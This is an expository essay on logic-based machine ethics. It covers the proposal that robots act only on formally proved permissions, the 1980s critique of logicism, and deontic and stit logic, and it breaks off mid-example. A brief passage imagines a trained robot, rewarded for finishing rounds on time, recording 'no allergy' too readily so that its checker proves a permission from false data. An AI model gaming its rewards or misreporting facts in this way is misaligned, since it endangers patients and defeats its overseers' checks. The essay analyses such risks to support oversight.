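# Formal logic as a basis for trustworthy machine ethics: the objections and the case for it

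## The proposal to let machines act only on proved permissions

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines whose own decisions respect ethical requirements. Since 2005, one group of researchers has defended a strict approach. People choose an ethical code, the set of rules and principles that will govern a machine in a given domain, such as a hospital ward. Software then blocks any action unless there is a formal logical proof that the code permits it.

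The proposal comes from Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello, then at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State. It belongs to logic-based AI (also logicist AI), in which people write a system's knowledge as formulas and the system derives conclusions by rules of inference. Most of today's well-known AI systems are instead neural networks, whose behaviour comes from numbers that a training process adjusts example by example, not from knowledge that someone has written down.

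### Formulas, proofs and the programs that look for them

A formula is a sentence in an artificial language with an exact grammar. In the simplest such language, propositional logic, letters stand for whole statements and a few symbols negate or join them: ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", → for "if … then". Let p stand for "the robot gives the drug" and q for "a doctor has prescribed the drug". Then p → q means "if the robot gives the drug, a doctor has prescribed it". First-order logic adds ∀x ("for every x"), ∃x ("there is an x"), and names for things and the relations between them, so that one formula can cover every patient.

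A rule of inference allows a new formula to be derived from existing ones based only on their form. The most familiar rule is modus ponens, which derives Q from P → Q and P. A proof is a finite series of such steps that leads from premises to a conclusion. *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) illustrates this with the theorem (p → q) → (¬q → ¬p), which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's program Logic Theorist proved in 1956.

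1. Suppose p → q.
2. Suppose ¬q.
3. Suppose, in order to refute it, p.
4. Lines 1 and 3 give q, by modus ponens.
5. Line 4 contradicts line 2, so the supposition in line 3 was wrong: ¬p.
6. Line 5 followed from supposing ¬q, so ¬q → ¬p.
7. Line 6 followed from supposing p → q, so (p → q) → (¬q → ¬p).

In the drug example, the theorem means that if the robot gives the drug only when a doctor has prescribed it, then it does not give the drug without a prescription. This is obvious without a proof, but the proof matters to the proposal because a program can verify each line without interpreting p and q. This is called proof checking, and it takes far less computation than finding the proof. If the rules are sound, the conclusion is true whenever the premises are true, but the rules do not guarantee that the premises are true.

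A theorem prover is a program that searches for a proof of a formula from given premises. Logicians write Φ ⊢ P when the formula P has a proof from the set of premises Φ. A model finder searches for a situation in which given formulas are all true. For example, let p mean that the robot has given the drug, and q that a doctor has prescribed it. A model finder can show that p does not follow from p → q and q by producing a case in which a doctor has prescribed the drug but the robot has not given it. Both premises are true in that case, and p is false.

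Model finders can also show that an ethical code is consistent, by producing a situation in which the whole code is true. Consistency matters because in ordinary logic every formula follows from a contradiction. If a hospital's code contradicts itself anywhere, a theorem prover working from that code can "prove" that any action is permissible.

A query to these programs can therefore produce a proof, a situation that shows there is no proof, or neither. Better engineering will not eliminate inconclusive outcomes, because Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every formula of first-order logic, whether it has a proof. This limit does not apply to some weaker logics, but even with those a program may run out of time.

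### How machine ethics became a field

The phrase "machine ethics" appeared in print as early as 1987, in an article by Mitchell Waldrop for *AI Magazine*, but the research field is younger. In their 2011 collection *Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson distinguish it from the older ethics of computing, which develops ethics for the people who use machines and always makes them responsible for preventing misuse. Machine ethics tries to give the machine itself principles, or a way of finding them.

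They give the cash dispenser as an example of a machine that hardly needs this, because its designers can foresee everything it might do and build in the safeguards. An eldercare robot, however, will meet situations that no designer listed. Anderson and Anderson report the philosopher James Moor's distinction between an "implicit ethical agent", which behaves acceptably because its designers arranged things that way, and an "explicit ethical agent", which represents the situation and the available actions and works out which action is ethically best. The cash dispenser fits the first description, and a robot that must derive its permissions from a written code is a clear case of the second.

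In November 2005, AAAI, then the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, held a three-day symposium on machine ethics in Arlington, Virginia. The computer scientist Michael Anderson chaired it with Chris Armen and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson. In *Robot Be Good*, the Andersons describe it as the first international symposium on the subject.

The nineteen papers that AAAI (2005) lists for the proceedings took varied approaches. One was about a mobile robot that runs on utilitarian principles, and another was about what statistics could do for ethics. In *Deontological Machine Ethics* (2005), Powers suggested that a machine could sort actions into forbidden, permissible and obligatory with a test from Kant, which checks whether the maxim behind an action is consistent. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) highlight a model that learns how to apply duties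 to cases of informed consent, a neural network that evaluates ethical decisions, a tool for analysing rules through past cases, and "an approach to mechanizing deontic logic".

In *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, Bill Hibbard complained that all but one of the symposium's papers on implementation relied on logic. The symposium had rejected his own paper, though the organisers offered him a poster. He seems to have undercounted the exceptions, given the paper on statistics and the model that learns about consent. But he had a serious underlying worry that an intelligent machine learns its own picture of the world from experience, and that this picture may override any ethics its makers wrote as formulas.

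In *Toward Ethical Robots via Mechanized Deontic Logic*, Arkoudas, Bringsjord and Bello mechanised a deontic logic, a logic with operators for what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. They took one that the philosopher John Horty had recently proposed for reasoning about what agents ought to do, and encoded its proof rules in Athena, Arkoudas's proof system, so that a computer could find or check proofs in the logic. They suggested that machine-checked proofs could establish that a robot's action is permissible or obligatory, and that the same proofs, put into English, could explain why. The 2006 article in *IEEE Intelligent Systems* turned this single implementation into a general method.

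### The method

In his 2000 essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", the computer scientist Bill Joy argued that technologies such as robotics might escape human control. Bringsjord and colleagues start from what they see as the engineering problem in that fear. They ask how people can ensure that a robot always behaves correctly, know this in advance for reasons stated in clear English, and know that the robot will keep to the particular code its human overseers chose. They answer that robots should perform only actions "that can be proved ethically permissible in a human-selected deontic logic".

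Human overseers first select an ethical code, in ordinary language, for a particular robot in a particular setting. Bringsjord and colleagues take no side between ethical theories and let the overseers mix them. The overseers could, for example, choose a utilitarian rule (judge by the consequences) for doses of painkiller and a deontological one (some acts are wrong whatever follows) for mercy killing. Besides stating general principles, the code must classify the specific things the robot might do, so a hospital's code has to sort medical procedures in each context into permissible, forbidden and obligatory.

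Logicians then translate the code into formulas. The 2006 article justified this step by saying that machines could not work directly with natural language and would not be able to for the foreseeable future. That reason is now dated, because a present-day language model accepts a page of rules in English. But the method needs a verdict derived from the rules by steps that somebody can check, and accepting the rules is not the same as doing that.

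Two further sets of formulas join the code, because a code by itself settles very little. One holds general truths that have nothing to do with ethics. It fixes a vocabulary (words such as "patient", "medication" and "surgical procedure") and states facts such as that if one moment is later than a second, and the second later than a third, then the first is later than the third. The other set describes the place where the robot works, down to the floor plan of the hospital. In the article's notation the formalised code is Φ_C, the general truths are Ω and the facts about the domain are Φ_D. The demand on the robot then comes to this: before it performs an action a, there must be a proof

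Φ_D ∪ Φ_C ∪ Ω ⊢ "a is permissible".

Suppose the code contains the rule that a robot may give a patient a drug if a doctor has prescribed it and the patient is not allergic to it. Suppose also that the facts about the ward include a morphine prescription for the patient in bed 4 and a test showing that she is not allergic to morphine. A theorem prover substitutes this patient and morphine into the rule, applies modus ponens, and proves that the robot may give her the drug. Without the allergy test, the permission no longer follows, and a model finder can show why by producing a situation in which everything on file is true and the patient is allergic. It does not follow that giving the drug is forbidden either, but the robot holds back because it has no proved permission.

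Requiring a proof of permission makes the machine cautious, because it holds back by default. A design that acted whenever it found no proof of prohibition would have given the morphine.

Next, programmers encode the logic's proof system, meaning its vocabulary, axioms and rules of inference, but not the mathematical theory of what makes its formulas true. Many theorem provers work by resolution, a technique that suits computers but produces proofs that hardly anybody can read. Bringsjord and colleagues call instead for natural deduction, the style of the seven-line proof above, in which one supposes something, sees what follows and then discharges the supposition. Mathematicians and philosophers already argue this way, so an overseer has some hope of following the robot's reasoning.

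Overseers need to follow the reasoning because the robot must consult people when its automated techniques give no verdict under the code. It suspends its behaviour while they work the case out with an interactive reasoning system, a program that lets them query theorem provers and model finders and build the answers into their own argument. They can reason about the logic as well as within it. In the article's hospital example, people compare four candidate codes by asking whether the best outcome is provable from each. Bringsjord (2006), in *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!*, a set of slides from the same year, wanted people involved because "machines are such dim reasoners".

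Allen and colleagues asked whether a machine that hands over to human controllers whenever every option might do harm is autonomous enough to be worth having. The same question arises for a robot that stops at every gap in its code. If the code covers few situations or the records are incomplete, the robot will stop often. Waiting can also do harm, for instance to a patient in pain, and the article has no account of what the robot should do then.

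The slides summarise the method in four steps: people select the theory, principles and rules; these are expressed as formulas in a deontic logic; software mechanises the logic; and every action must be provably permissible, with proofs that can be translated into smooth English. *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, a 2021 paper from the same group, still describes its machine ethics as resting on four general steps.

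### What the proofs have to establish

Whatever the code, Bringsjord and colleagues want proofs of two conditions:

- robots take only permissible actions;
- robots perform every relevant action that is obligatory for them, subject to ties and conflicts among the actions available.

A robot that never moves satisfies the requirement to take only permissible actions, provided that standing still is permissible. But it fails the requirement to perform obligatory actions if, for example, its ethical code obliges it to deliver pain medication at six o'clock.

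The qualification about ties and conflicts covers cases where obligations compete. Two patients may need the same injection from one robot at the same moment, with no reason to treat one first, or the code may require two things that the robot cannot do together. The article leaves the outcome in such cases to the particular code and logic.

Neither condition requires the code to be a good one, so a harsh code with an accurate formalisation would meet both. Bringsjord and colleagues accept this because they mean to supply technology for whatever ethics the overseers hold. Anderson and Anderson are more restrictive and think it unwise to build autonomous machines for areas where ethicists disagree about correct behaviour. The two positions are closer on cases where people cannot formulate a code. Bringsjord and colleagues concede that their approach is powerless there, and they recommend that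 nobody deploy robots in life-or-death situations whose governing principles experts cannot state in clear English or another natural language.

Its defenders make a stronger claim in the slides than in the article. In the slides, Bringsjord told his audience that "Logic is our only hope". The article presents logic as a very promising approach and allows that a different one might succeed, although its authors do not see one. The milder claim is the one worth testing, because the article gives reasons for it and those reasons do not rule out every alternative.

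Critics' main objections are that logic-based AI has failed in general, so ethics is a poor place to try it again; that logics of action leave out what matters in the decisions machines really face; and that proofs take too long for a machine that has to act. Bringsjord and colleagues anticipated the first and third objections, and added a difficulty of their own, that a robot needs guidance when somebody has already broken an obligation. Their main argument in favour is that a proof gives better grounds for trusting a machine than any run of successful trials. They also argue that ethicists already reason from stated principles, and that logic has served computer science remarkably well.

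## The general critique of logic-based AI

Researchers spent decades trying to build general intelligence from formulas and rules of inference, and they failed. If logic itself was at fault, ethics looks like a poor place to try it again, because moral decisions draw on so much of what people know about the world and one another. Most of the arguments that logic was at fault date from the late 1980s, when logicists and their critics debated in journals and at workshops. Those arguments were about intelligence in general, so even if they succeed against logicism, they may not rule out a more modest use of logic.

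In 1978 Patrick Hayes called for an all-out effort to formalise commonsense knowledge in first-order logic, and a small community of researchers took it up. Drew McDermott of Yale University, who had been a prominent advocate of logic, argued in *A critique of pure reason* (McDermott, 1987) that the effort rested on a mistake about reasoning. John McCarthy of Stanford University took the opposing side. He had proposed in 1958 that an intelligent program should hold its knowledge as sentences. In *Logic in AI* (McCarthy, 1986), he called McDermott's article a recantation and thought it might state the difficulties more sharply than logic's long-standing opponents had.

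### McDermott's attack on deduction

McDermott starts from the logicists' own argument, which has five steps:

1. An intelligent program needs a great deal of knowledge.
2. The program must represent that knowledge somehow.
3. People can and should write the knowledge down before they write the program.
4. The notation needs a semantics, an account of what its sentences mean, and the logician Alfred Tarski's is the only candidate.
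5. A significant part of reasoning is deduction.

In Tarski's semantics, an interpretation ties formulas to a situation by assigning an object to each name and a relation to each relation word. These assignments determine which formulas are true. A conclusion follows from premises if it is true in every situation in which they are all true. Deduction draws only such conclusions.

The third step depends on the fifth. If most reasoning is deductive, the sentences in a program's memory determine what it may conclude, and people can write them without knowing how the program will use them. But even a perfect list of sentences leaves most of the program's reasoning unexplained if little of that reasoning is deductive.

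Logicists usually left the fifth step unstated, and McDermott thought it was false. *Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986), an unsigned note in McCarthy's files, quotes McDermott's central claim: "Unfortunately, very few interesting inferences are deductions." One of his examples is inferring why a soda cup is empty. Somebody may have drunk the soda, or it may have spilled. The empty cup is compatible with both, so a person who settles on one has guessed at the best explanation rather than deduced it.

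In *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), McCarthy concedes the example but holds that deduction is still an essential part of the reasoning about the cup. The unsigned note argues more boldly that the important question is which inferences a machine can usefully carry out by deduction, however people make them. Someone who has never studied geometry may picture a triangle and see that equal sides go with equal angles. Geometers can derive the same conclusion step by step, and AI systems would be much worse at handling shapes if they could not make such deductions.

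This is a good reply to the charge that logicists misunderstand human psychology. It is weaker support for their programme, because the note adds that every such extension of deductive mathematics took many years of foundational work and that commonsense physics will too. McCarthy likewise admitted that nobody had yet written down what people know independently of how they use it.

Nils Nilsson, also at Stanford, set out the logicist position in *Logic and Artificial Intelligence*, written for a workshop at MIT in June 1987 and published in its final form in 1991. The draft (Nilsson, 1987) treats deduction as one component of reasoning among others and argues that extra premises can turn a guess into a deduction. Nobody can deduce that all emeralds are green from seeing a few green ones. But if a machine already holds that all emeralds share a colour and that a thing has only one colour,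 it can deduce from a single green emerald that they are all green. The deduction is sound, but most of the discovery lies in learning that emeralds share a colour, and the machine must get that premise from somewhere else.

McDermott considered six defences of logicism and rejected them all. McCarthy went through them by name and did not defend every one:

- **Idealisation.** Deduction is a simplified picture of reasoning, as a frictionless surface is a simplified picture of motion. McCarthy agrees, but says that somebody must still explain how a reasoner sets up the simplification and keeps it in working order, which is only partly a matter of deduction.
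- **Vocabulary.** Formalising a subject gives its words exact technical senses. McCarthy accepts this too, provided that nobody slips the ordinary connotations of a word back in later without changing the axioms.
- **Queen of the sciences.** McCarthy endorses this defence in a single line and adds no argument.
- **Metatheory.** A second theory, about how to use the first, directs the deductions. McDermott objected that there is nothing to say about this idea in general and too much to say in any particular case. McCarthy does not count it as a defence, because the first theory has to be right anyway.
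- **Deducto-technology.** Research on deduction has produced useful tools, above all logic programming, in which a program consists of logical rules. McCarthy takes this as a good clue, but thinks that logic programming cannot supply all the logic an intelligent program needs.
- **Nonmonotonic logic.** Logicians can extend deduction so that a program may draw a conclusion provisionally and withdraw it later. McCarthy rested most of his optimism on this one.

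Jon Doyle, then at Carnegie Mellon University, largely agreed with McDermott. In *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology* (1987), he pointed out that most of the conclusions that follow from an agent's beliefs are a waste of time to draw. Which ones are worth drawing depends on what the agent wants, so two agents with the same beliefs could be "competent or comatose". Logic determines which conclusions follow from the beliefs, but not which one the agent should pursue next.

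### The frame problem and the qualification problem

Logicists faced more specific difficulties with machines that act in a changing world, including the frame problem, which is the problem of specifying what an action leaves unchanged.

Suppose a hospital robot is in the pharmacy, where the drug cabinet is locked. Its knowledge base contains the rule that after the robot moves to a place, it is at that place. The robot moves to bed 4. A theorem prover can derive that the robot is at bed 4, but not that the cabinet is still locked, because no formula connects the cabinet with the robot's movements. A model finder could produce a situation in which every formula is true and the cabinet unlocks as the robot leaves.

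Programmers can add the missing formula: if the cabinet is locked and the robot goes somewhere, the cabinet is still locked afterwards. But they need one for almost every pairing of an action with a property that can change. With 20 actions and 50 such properties, that is nearly 1,000 formulas, almost all of them too obvious for a person to mention.

In 1971 Richard Fikes and Nilsson avoided the frame problem in a planning program named STRIPS. They listed what each action makes true and what it makes false, and the program left everything else in its database unchanged. Nilsson's article lists STRIPS among the approaches to the problem. In *Rigor mortis* (1991), Lawrence Birnbaum of Northwestern University objects that logicists cannot take credit for it. He argues that STRIPS is the opposite of logicism because it edits a database with a procedure and does not derive anything.

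Raymond Reiter found a solution within ordinary logic, which he published in 1991. He wrote one formula for each property, collecting all the ways in which that property can change. With ∨ for "or" and ↔ for "exactly when", the formula for the cabinet is:

locked after action a ↔ (a is locking the cabinet) ∨ (locked before a ∧ ¬(a is unlocking the cabinet)).

Moving to bed 4 neither locks nor unlocks the cabinet, so if the cabinet was locked before, it stays locked. Fifty properties need 50 such formulas, plus one for each of the 20 actions to state when it is possible, so 70 formulas replace nearly 1,000. This reduction depends on the assumption that the formulas list every cause of change, so Reiter solved the problem of stating what stays the same only for people who know all those causes. If somebody forces the cabinet open with a screwdriver and the formula omits this, the robot will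 derive the false conclusion that the cabinet is still locked.

The qualification problem is the problem of stating every condition an action needs to succeed. Nilsson illustrates it with an example of McCarthy's. If the fuel tank is not empty and you turn the key, the car will start, unless the carburettor is broken, the tank is full of water, or there is a potato in the exhaust pipe. The list has no obvious end, and the designer probably won't think of some conditions, such as the potato, until somebody mentions them.

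Ordinary logic handles this badly because it is monotonic, meaning that adding a premise never removes a conclusion. If "the car will start" follows from the fuel and the key, it still follows after the potato is added to the premises, which leaves the machine with a contradiction. Nonmonotonic reasoning allows new information to cancel old conclusions. Nilsson's example is the rule that a ripe apple is edible unless it is abnormal. McCarthy's method, circumscription, considers only the situations that contain as few abnormal things as the known facts allow. Given only that an apple is ripe, a machine therefore assumes that it is normal and concludes that it is edible. If the machine is then given the facts that the apple is wormy and that wormy apples are abnormal, it withdraws the conclusion. Reiter had proposed a related device in 1980, a default rule that applies only if certain information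 is absent.

The method soon ran into trouble of its own, and McCarthy gives an example from his colleague Vladimir Lifschitz that fits in three lines. A robot will try to put block A on block B, and then block B on block C. It can normally move a block, but never one with something on top of it. Let a1 and a2 mean that the first and second attempts succeed, and ab1 and ab2 that something abnormal interferes with them:

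- ¬ab1 → a1
- a1 → ¬a2
- ¬ab2 → a2

The two attempts cannot both be normal, because a successful first move leaves block A on top of B and so prevents the second. At least one attempt must therefore be abnormal. People expect the first move to succeed and the second to fail, which involves one abnormality. But there is also only one abnormality if the first move fails for no reason and the second succeeds. Since a1 → ¬a2 is equivalent to a2 → ¬a1, the three formulas are symmetric between the two attempts, and circumscription gives no ground for preferring either outcome.

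Steve Hanks and McDermott made the same point with a more memorable case. Somebody loads a gun, time passes, and somebody fires it at Fred. People conclude that Fred is dead, but circumscription also permits a situation in which the gun becomes unloaded in the meantime, for no apparent reason, and Fred lives.

Several logicists responded with the principle that things should happen as late as possible, which keeps the gun loaded until it goes off. Birnbaum tested this on a small variation in which we learn that Fred survived. The principle then implies that the gun became unloaded in the split second before the shot, which nobody would believe. He thought people conclude that Fred is dead in the original case because they prefer accounts in which events have known causes. Their confidence depends, in his view, on how complete they think their knowledge of the causes is, so they would be less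 sure if they had left the room for twenty minutes.

McCarthy had reached much the same diagnosis with the blocks. There is no known reason for the first move to fail, but its success is a reason for the second to fail, so a good formalism would have to express reasons or causes. In October 1986 he reported that his group had two new formalisms that gave the right answer about Fred. Birnbaum still found severe defects in every proposed solution to the puzzle. By then the logicists had techniques that worked on chosen examples, with no assurance that they would work on the next one.

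### Cases, contradictions and the universal framework

In his reply to Nilsson's article, Birnbaum credited logicists with directing attention to what an intelligent system needs to know. He also accepted that knowledge in the form of sentences is easier to apply to new purposes than knowledge built into procedures. But he complained that logicists had little to say about how a machine might reason by analogy, make a faulty guess and then repair it, or generalize from concrete cases. People rely heavily on such cases, and often draw a general lesson from one memorable experience.

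This would matter less if logicists treated logic as one approach among several. Although Nilsson writes that successful systems will probably combine techniques, Birnbaum thought that in practice logicists saw logic as the universal framework in which all of AI must ultimately be expressed. On that view, vision, memory or the control of movement would not really count as AI.

Nilsson expected efficient systems to do much of their reasoning by calculating directly on data structures, for instance by looking up a category in a tree, and to keep deduction as a powerful fallback. Yet his article also describes logicists as aiming to put all knowledge into sentences, including knowledge about how to use knowledge. Birnbaum replied with evidence from QA3, an early system in which Cordell Green applied theorem proving to planning and programming. QA3's ability to solve harder problems, such as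 the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, depended critically on how Green had formulated the axioms. Even when two sets of axioms have the same consequences, a program may find a proof from one set but not the other. People who write down knowledge without considering how it will be used may therefore write it in a useless form.

Birnbaum's most relevant example for machine ethics is the conflict among his own beliefs about abortion. He believed that abortion should be freely available and that killing a human being is unacceptable except in self-defence, so he had decided that fetuses are not human beings. But he also felt that abortion was somehow bad, and had qualms about a woman conceiving in order to supply fetal tissue for transplants. He could not explain those reservations if fetuses are not human beings, and concluded that his beliefs conflicted. A logicist can always remove the conflict by adding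 qualifications, but Birnbaum suspected that more examples would require an absurd number of them.

Carl Hewitt of MIT thought that contradiction was the underlying problem and that McDermott had missed it. *Metacritique of Mcdermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (Hewitt, 1986) gives the example of a company setting a price. A higher price tends to raise profit on each sale and reduce market share. A theory about profit implies that the company should raise the price, while a theory about market share implies the negation of that conclusion. Both derivations are correct, and deduction provides no way to choose between them. Hewitt wanted organisations to settle such conflicts through "due process", meaning debate and negotiation that leave a record of how the decision was made.

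Nilsson answered that scientists also keep contradictory theories and use each where it works, with a further theory to determine which one applies. This avoids the problem that any statement follows from a contradiction. But Birnbaum pointed out that it also abandons the idea of knowledge independent of its use, which was the logicists' reason for writing the knowledge first.

### Learning

McCarthy's best argument for storing knowledge as sentences was that a machine could use them for purposes its designer had not foreseen. Birnbaum observed that applying an old lesson to a new purpose is a kind of learning, and that logicists had no theory of learning. Their semantics even made learning hard to describe. For example, Nilsson imagines a robot with a rule for painting boxes green. Its memory contains the sentences that all blue things are boxes and that object G17 is blue, but it does not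 paint G17 until it has derived the sentence "G17 is a box". Deriving that sentence changes what the robot does, but by Tarski's semantics the sentence adds no information, since it is true in every situation in which the other two are.

Bill Hibbard, who protested against the programme of the 2005 machine ethics symposium, considered learning more fundamental than logic. His *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics* describes reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its behaviour to gain rewards, as the essence of intelligence. Such a system has to work out which of its earlier actions earned a later reward. This is called the credit assignment problem. Hibbard thought that an intelligent mind solves it by learning a model of the world in which it can trace causes and effects, and that logic and symbols develop inside that model. He therefore argued that designers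 should put ethics into the rewards, because learning starts from them.

He was right that the symposium paid little attention to learning, and AI later developed in his direction. But people who use rewards still have to specify what they want. Someone who rewards a robot for relieving pain has to decide how much risk from the drug is acceptable, just as someone writing an ethical code does. Rewards also influence what a machine tends to do over many occasions, whereas Bringsjord and colleagues want to know whether a particular dose is permissible before the robot gives it.

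### The dispute in 2026

McCarthy said that logicists would lose if somebody found a different way of doing things that was much better and was not "just logic in disguise". That has happened in the effort to build general intelligence. Neural networks trained on very large collections of text, images and other data now lead on nearly every general task, and nobody began by writing their knowledge down as axioms.

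Nilsson expected that if the logicist thesis was wrong, each application would need its own specialised procedures, and he thought there were far too many applications for that to be practical. A single trained network now serves a great many of them, a possibility his two alternatives left out. The critics did not foresee this either. Birnbaum compared connectionism, the name then used for neural network research, to logicism because he thought both took their technical foundation from outside AI.

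McCarthy also predicted that anyone who devised a formalism able to express general commonsense knowledge in communicable form would end up reintroducing most of logic. That prediction is still unresolved. A neural network's knowledge is not in communicable form, because it consists of numbers that nobody can read as a list of statements. The network can produce statements in English, but a reader cannot check that they describe what in those numbers produced its behaviour.

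Some researchers on neural networks have gone further and dismissed symbols altogether. Geoffrey Hinton compared continued work on them to funding research on petrol engines, and in 2020 he predicted that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, would be able to do everything. He also argued that crows solve puzzles without manipulating strings of symbols. Vaishak Belle, of the University of Edinburgh, replies in his 2025 position paper *On the relevance of logic for AI* that logicists never claimed to find symbols inside brains. They wanted an exact account of what follows from what, and engineers can use one without copying a brain, just as they built aeroplanes without feathers.

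Belle also points out that logic can handle more than statements that are either true or false. Fuzzy logic gives statements degrees of truth between 0 and 1. If one statement has the value 0.6 and another 0.4, a common rule gives their conjunction the smaller value, 0.4. Engineers use other logical tools, which handle real numbers, to verify systems that involve continuous quantities. Researchers can also add a logical constraint to a network's loss function, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, so that breaking the constraint increases the loss. Belle reports that networks trained this way need fewer examples than networks that must learn the constraint from data, and that some designs guarantee that the output satisfies it.

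Belle's case for logic is much more modest than McCarthy's. It gives logic a supporting role in systems that get most of their abilities from learning, and does not revive the hope of writing down common sense first. His examples of unreliable networks will soon be outdated as networks improve. The guarantees are a better argument, because a network that usually satisfies a constraint is still different from one that cannot violate it.

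### Whether the critique reaches logic used as a constraint

Bringsjord and colleagues concede in their 2006 article that approaches without logic may be preferable in some contexts. This is consistent with their proposal, which requires proof that an action is permitted but does not restrict where the idea for it comes from. Whether a neural network or a nurse suggests giving a patient morphine, the robot needs a proof that its ethical code permits it.

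McDermott's main argument does not count against this demand. It refutes the premise that a significant part of reasoning is deduction, but a constraint requires deduction to answer only one kind of question, whether an action is permissible given this code and these facts. Gregory Wheeler makes a similar distinction in *Applied Logic without Psychologism*, which defends logic as a general language for representing things but rejects the view that it supplies the norms of reasoning as such.

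Several commentators who rejected logic as a theory of thinking still valued it as a check. Daniel Bobrow and Mark Stefik, of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, thought McDermott had not gone far enough. But in *Searching Beyond Reason* (1987) they recommend logic for showing people the assumptions and steps that lead to a conclusion, and other methods for finding it. Hewitt notes that different people can check a proof at different times and places using only its text, which adds to their confidence in it. For Doyle, the lasting attraction of logicism is the principle that people should specify what a system should do before they build it. These writers had no stake in defending logicism, so their agreement is some evidence that logic is useful as a check.

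Other parts of the critique do apply here. A proof that an action is permitted needs premises about the patient, which the robot has to get from sensors and records. Judging from a patient's face and breathing that she is in pain takes the same kind of inference as explaining the empty soda cup. McCarthy said similarly that, within a model of a situation, a reasoner can do something very like proving that a plan will work, but that deciding whether the model fits the world well enough also takes other kinds of reasoning. The same limit applies to a proof that the robot may give morphine.

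The qualification problem also applies to ethical rules, which have exceptions just as a rule about starting cars does. A prescription and a clear allergy test may not be enough to justify giving the drug to the patient in bed 4, because a nurse may have given her a dose ten minutes ago, or the prescription may belong to another patient with the same name. A ward involves a narrower range of situations than common sense as a whole, so its overseers can list more of the exceptions that matter, but they cannot be certain the list is complete.

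Overseers also have to choose how the robot treats the exceptions they did list. If the robot may assume that no exception applies until it learns otherwise, it will stop less often than if it must prove each one absent. Under that assumption, however, the proof shows only that the robot's records contain no reason against the dose. Overseers might reasonably allow the assumption for a glass of water but not for morphine.

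Contradiction does less damage to a robot's ethical code than it did to logicism. Birnbaum showed that a person's moral beliefs can conflict, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to describe those beliefs in ordinary logic. But people write an ethical code, so they can revise it until a model finder confirms that it is consistent. Hewitt's point still applies in a different form, because the overseers cannot use deduction to decide which of two conflicting rules should take priority. They must decide that themselves before the robot starts work, or have it stop and ask them.

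Two objections concern specifying first and proving afterwards. Bobrow and Stefik thought that writing knowledge down without testing it in use was a retreat to armchair science, and they recommended a repeated cycle of writing, trying and correcting. The 2006 method can include this cycle if the overseers revise the code after trials. Birnbaum cites a 1979 article by Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis against the hope of proving that programs meet their specifications, and doubts that such proofs will be any easier for AI systems. But proving that a code permits one dose for one patient is a far smaller task than proving something about all the behaviour of a large program.

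A separate checker partly addresses Hibbard's worry about learned models overriding written ethics, because the learned part of the robot can propose an action but cannot alter the ethical code or skip the proof. However, the learned part may still supply the facts used in the proof. If training has rewarded the robot for finishing its drug rounds on time, it may also have taught it to record "no allergy" too readily, and the checker would then validly derive a permission from a false premise. The overseers therefore need to control where the premises come from as well as what the code contains.

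## How a logic of action states what an agent ought to do

The method requires a proof that "a is permissible", and a program cannot search for one until that phrase has an exact meaning. Deontic logicians define it by adding operators to ordinary logic, along with axioms and rules for reasoning about them. In 2006, Bringsjord and colleagues considered a simple deontic logic, found that it could not represent agents, and chose Horty's logic instead.

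### Standard deontic logic

Standard deontic logic (SDL) is the simplest deontic logic. It adds one symbol, ○, to propositional logic, and ○P means "it ought to be the case that P". The other deontic words follow by definition. P is forbidden if ○¬P, and permitted if ¬○¬P, in other words if it is not the case that P ought to be false. The logic has two rules of inference and three axioms:

- **Rule 1:** from a proof of P, infer ○P.
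- **Rule 2:** from P and P → Q, infer Q (modus ponens).
- **A1:** every tautology, meaning every formula that is true whatever its letters stand for, such as p ∨ ¬p.
- **A2:** ○(P → Q) → (○P → ○Q).
- **A3:** ○P → ¬○¬P.

Rule 1 applies only when P can be proved from logic alone, so the fact that a patient is in pain does not imply that she ought to be.

Under A2, if a conditional and its antecedent are both obligatory, so is its consequent. Suppose it ought to be that if a patient gets a dose, somebody records it (○(d → r)), and that the patient ought to get the dose (○d). By A2, the first formula implies ○d → ○r, and modus ponens then gives ○r, so somebody ought to record the dose. A3 excludes codes that require both a thing and its opposite.

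Logicians explain ○ with possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. In an ideal world, everything that ought to be so is so. ○P is true if P is true in all the ideal worlds, and A3 amounts to the assumption that there is at least one ideal world.

These rules have odd results. The formula p → (p ∨ q) is a tautology, so Rule 1 and A2 together give ○p → ○(p ∨ q). If you ought to mail a letter, then you ought to mail it or burn it. Alf Ross devised this puzzle, and *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective* (Pigozzi and van der Torre, 2017) reports that logicians typically blame it on the English word "or". The derived formula does not permit anyone to burn the letter, so a programmer who let a robot treat it as a choice between two acceptable actions would have made a serious mistake.

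A bigger problem for robots is that SDL has no agents or actions. The formula "it ought to be the case that the patient in bed 4 gets morphine" does not assign the job to anyone. A robot and a nurse could both accept it and each leave the morphine to the other.

Bringsjord and colleagues argue that adding the agent to the statement, as in "it ought to be the case that the robot gives the morphine," is not enough, because the statement still describes how the world ought to be and not what the robot ought to do. They trace this reading to the philosophers Alexius Meinong and Roderick Chisholm. In many cases the two are equivalent, but they differ when an action has more than one possible outcome. Explaining how they differ requires an account of action.

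### Choices in a branching future

The philosophers Nuel Belnap, Michael Perloff and Ming Xu developed stit logic, short for "seeing to it that". They picture time as a tree that branches towards the future. Each point on the tree is a moment, and each complete path through the tree is a history, one full course events could take.

At a given moment, an agent can usually narrow down the possible histories but not select a single one, because chance and other agents also affect what happens. Stit logic therefore represents each of the agent's choices as the set of histories that remain possible if the agent makes that choice. Every history through the moment belongs to exactly one of these choices.

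Suppose a robot beside bed 4 can give the patient a dose of morphine or hold it back, and four histories run through that moment:

- h1: the robot gives the dose and the pain eases.
- h2: the robot gives the dose and the pain continues.
- h3: the robot holds the dose back and the pain eases anyway.
- h4: the robot holds the dose back and the pain continues.

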